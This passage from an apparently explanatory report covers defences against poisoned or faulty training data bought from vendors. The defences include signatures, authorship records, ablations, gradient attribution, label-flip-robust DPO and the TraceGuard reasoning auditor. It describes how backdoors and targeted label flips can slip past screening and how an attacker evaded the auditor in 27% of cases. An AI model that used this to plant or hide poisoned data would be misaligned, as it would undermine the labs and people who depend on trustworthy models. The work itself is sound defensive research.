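| Faults listed for ScienceAgentBench | 10 of 12 (11 of 12) | 41% (52%) |

The confirmation rate for Terminal-Bench 2 is a minimum, because the maintainers did not repair every fault. On a strict reading of the experts' review, about a quarter of the major findings were wrong. A lab that deleted every flagged task would lose many good ones and keep faulty ones the system had missed.

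Wang and colleagues audited some benchmarks both with and without recorded attempts. With only the files, the agent found about half of the major faults it found when it also had the attempts. Experts checked 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified that drew on attempts, and confirmed 92% of them. An AI auditor may still share misconceptions with the model in training, so experts should also check some tasks the auditor has passed.

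### Records of origin

A poisoned task can work perfectly, so the lab also needs to know who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. A writing log records when text appeared and what the contractor pasted or revised. It can show whether the contractor typed a 600-word memo over two hours, with many corrections, or pasted it in one second. But a contractor can retype a chatbot's answer from a phone screen, and an honest contractor may draft in another program and paste the result.

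A digital signature can show that a batch has not changed. The vendor's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs it with a secret key. The lab computes the hash of the batch it receives and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it. If the check passes, the batch is the same one the key holder signed.

The signature doesn't prove that the work is correct or that a person wrote it. If an employee or an intruder edits the items before the vendor signs them, the signature will cover the altered version. The vendor can reduce this risk by signing each item when the contractor submits it and again after review, and by storing the signing keys separately from the database. After a breach like Mercor's, customers could identify any item that had changed since approval, provided the intruders had not taken the keys.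 The computing costs almost nothing, though the vendor has to build and protect the system.

The lab also needs a record of who wrote and reviewed each item. Suppose 500 contractors have each written 20 tasks and the lab finds three bad ones by the same author. The record lets the lab start with that author's other 17 tasks and whatever else the same reviewer approved, rather than having to consider all 9,997 remaining tasks. However, the record identifies only an account, which its owner may have rented to someone else.

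Labs have said little about which of these records they receive. OpenAI can log work on Feather, its own platform, and vendors already monitor contractors, but it is not publicly known whether any lab requires signed batches.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

A program that captures the screen once a minute, as Outlier's does on some projects, takes 1,740 screenshots a week if a contractor works 29 hours. Many contractors use their own computers at home, so the screenshots may show private messages, medical appointments or bank accounts. Keystroke logs can contain passwords. A breach at the vendor would expose the screenshots and logs along with the training data.

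Most of the useful evidence doesn't require such broad surveillance. A vendor can log edits only in the contractor's task window and give the lab a code for each worker instead of a name. These logs would miss a chatbot open in another window, though even full-screen capture would miss one on a phone. Deleting the logs after a few months would protect workers further, but would leave a lab with less evidence if it discovered a problem a year later. The vendor could keep the signatures and author codes for longer, because they reveal much less about a person's life.

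### Training with and without a batch

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) reports that, in a stress test at Anthropic, data that passed safety screening could still make a model misaligned. A lab therefore has reason to test how training on the data changes a model, in addition to screening the data itself.

The most direct test is an ablation, in which a lab trains models with and without a batch of data and compares the results. The lab can use small models to save money. Some large Chinese developers reportedly run ablations on vendors' data. The comparison can reveal that a batch adds nothing or makes the model worse, even if the lab can't identify which items are responsible.

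Small effects are hard to detect. If each model is tested on a different set of 1,000 questions and answers about 60% correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A batch that lowers accuracy by one point would go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 19,000 questions for each model, although giving both models the same questions removes some of the random variation. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so the lab should repeat them.

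The comparison can miss a backdoor even if both models also train on the lab's usual mixture, and the data may affect a small model differently than it would a frontier model.

### Tracing behaviour back to items

Data attribution estimates which training items contributed to a particular behaviour. One common method uses gradients. An item's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. The lab computes the gradient g for each item and for some examples of the bad behaviour, then scores the item by how well they line up:

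score = average of g(item) · g(bad example)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the results. The score is high when training on the item would push the model in the same direction as training on the bad behaviour.

Full gradients have billions of numbers, so *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used only the last four blocks of the model and compressed the gradients to 64 numbers per layer. Processing 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight H100 chips, which would cost about $24 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

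The researchers tested the method on models that behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming after training on insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code by how well each matched the models' harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure piece scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

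At these rates, the scores would help a lab choose which items to read but not which to delete. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are harmful, and the scores of harmful and harmless items follow bell curves of equal width. If the lab read the 500 highest-scoring items, it would find about 45 harmful ones at the Mistral rate and 10 at the Qwen rate, compared with 5 if it read 500 at random.

Reddy and colleagues then removed the fifth of the open training set Tulu 3 that best matched a collection of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest mostly kept their abilities and were harder to jailbreak, with the success rate of one automated attack falling by up to 22%. The removed items included ordinary-looking material such as failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems. But a lab could hardly discard a fifth of the expert data it had paid for, and the method needs examples of the bad behaviour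 before it can start, so it can't search for a backdoor nobody has seen.

Attribution also works on preference comparisons. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) flipped labels in an Anthropic dataset to create a bias towards long or flattering answers, then trained a reward model on it. Influence functions, which estimate how each item affects the model's errors on a trusted set, found the biased labels better than the other methods tested. Natural biases may be less distinct than these artificial ones.

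### Training that tolerates flipped labels

A lab can also try to limit the damage from bad comparisons it never finds. Most research on this concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model. For each answer, let s be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. DPO adjusts the model to raise

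P = 1/(1 + exp(-β × (s_preferred - s_rejected)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β × s in place of the reward, where β sets how close the model stays to its starting point.

An October 2026 study, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tests several ways to protect DPO. Trimming removes the comparisons whose labels would change training most if flipped. These are the pairs whose two answers differ most in their features, so the lab can identify them without knowing which labels are false. Another method adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. An older method corrects for random flips using an assumed flip rate.

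The researchers flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons derived from Reddit. They measured how much each model's preferences among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on clean data, with a score of 0 meaning no difference.

| Method | Random flips | Flips of the most influential pairs | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
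| Correction for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

No method did best in every column. The correction for random errors worked well on random errors, but under the targeted attack it left the model almost four times as far off as standard DPO. Trimming alone also did slightly worse than standard DPO under that attack, because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and discarded many informative honest ones. A lab therefore has to guess whether it faces careless raters or an attacker before choosing a method.

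Protection also has a drawback when the data is sound. With no flipped labels, the penalty alone moved the model by 0.069. In smaller tests on three datasets, the methods with a penalty did worse than standard DPO when only 5% of labels were flipped, a rate closer to those in attacks other researchers have studied. The main experiments also applied a simple formula to fixed summaries of text, and nobody trained a language model. The results give labs reason to test these methods, but it is too early to rely on them.

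### Auditing the trained model's reasoning

If poisoned data gets through every earlier check, a lab may still notice its effects when people use the model. *TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes small models trained to audit a larger model's reasoning. They label each step as supported or unsupported by the question and the earlier steps, find where the reasoning first breaks down, and classify whether it contains an attack.

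The researchers tested it on 4,100 pieces of honest and corrupted reasoning. Their score combined missed attacks and false alarms, and a verdict counted only if every step's label was correct. An auditor with 4 billion parameters averaged 93.5%, while a model with 20 billion parameters and no special training averaged between 32% and 42%, depending on the type of attack.

The auditor wrongly flagged 7% of uncorrupted reasoning. At that rate, if 10 of 10,000 pieces were corrupt and it caught them all, about 700 of its 710 alarms would be false. An attacker who could rewrite the reasoning up to 20 times got past it in 27% of cases. When the researchers trained it only on common-sense questions, its score on symbolic problems fell by 48 points. The small auditor's advantages are speed and privacy rather than accuracy, since GPT-5.6 with suitable instructions scored over 99%.

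TraceGuard also checks only the reasoning the model writes down, and it was not tested on vendors' data. A lab could try TraceGuard on the worked solutions it buys, where the tool might detect reasoning that switches to a different problem halfway through. There is no public evidence that a frontier lab uses it.

### Spending a fixed budget

A lab that cannot afford every check on every item should spend first where a dollar prevents the most harm. If a review would find any fault, its value per dollar is

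(chance of a fault × harm if the lab misses it) / cost of the review

Suppose a lab has $100,000 to check a large set of preference comparisons and 1,000 RL tasks that share five grader templates. It counts the loss from a faulty task as the $2,400 of computing the task would waste. A faulty template would affect 200 tasks and waste $480,000. The 73% in the table comes from the experts' review of AI findings, while the other probabilities and the review costs are assumptions.

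| What the lab reviews | Chance of a fault | Harm if missed | Cost of review | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader template | 10% | $480,000 | $5,000 | $9.60 |
| Task that an AI auditor flagged | 73% | $2,400 | $250 | $7.01 |
| Task with no flag | 5% | $2,400 | $250 | $0.48 |
| Preference comparison | 10% | $1 | $8 | $0.01 |

The lab might spend $5,000 on automated checks of all 1,000 tasks, $25,000 on the five templates, and $62,500 on expert review of 250 flagged tasks. With the remaining $7,500, it could review 30 randomly chosen unflagged tasks. Those reviews prevent less harm than they cost, but they test the assumption that only 5% of unflagged tasks are faulty. For the comparisons, gold questions and agreement measures are much cheaper than individual review.

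Wasted computing is a poor measure of the harm from poisoning, because one poisoned item may do nothing while 100 from the same person may plant a backdoor. The lab could therefore budget for reading ten agent traces from every author. If an author had poisoned all of their traces and a reader had a 30% chance of recognising each one, reading ten would give a 97% chance of noticing at least one. Automated screening that catches 8% of poisoned traces would have only a 57% chance with the same ten.
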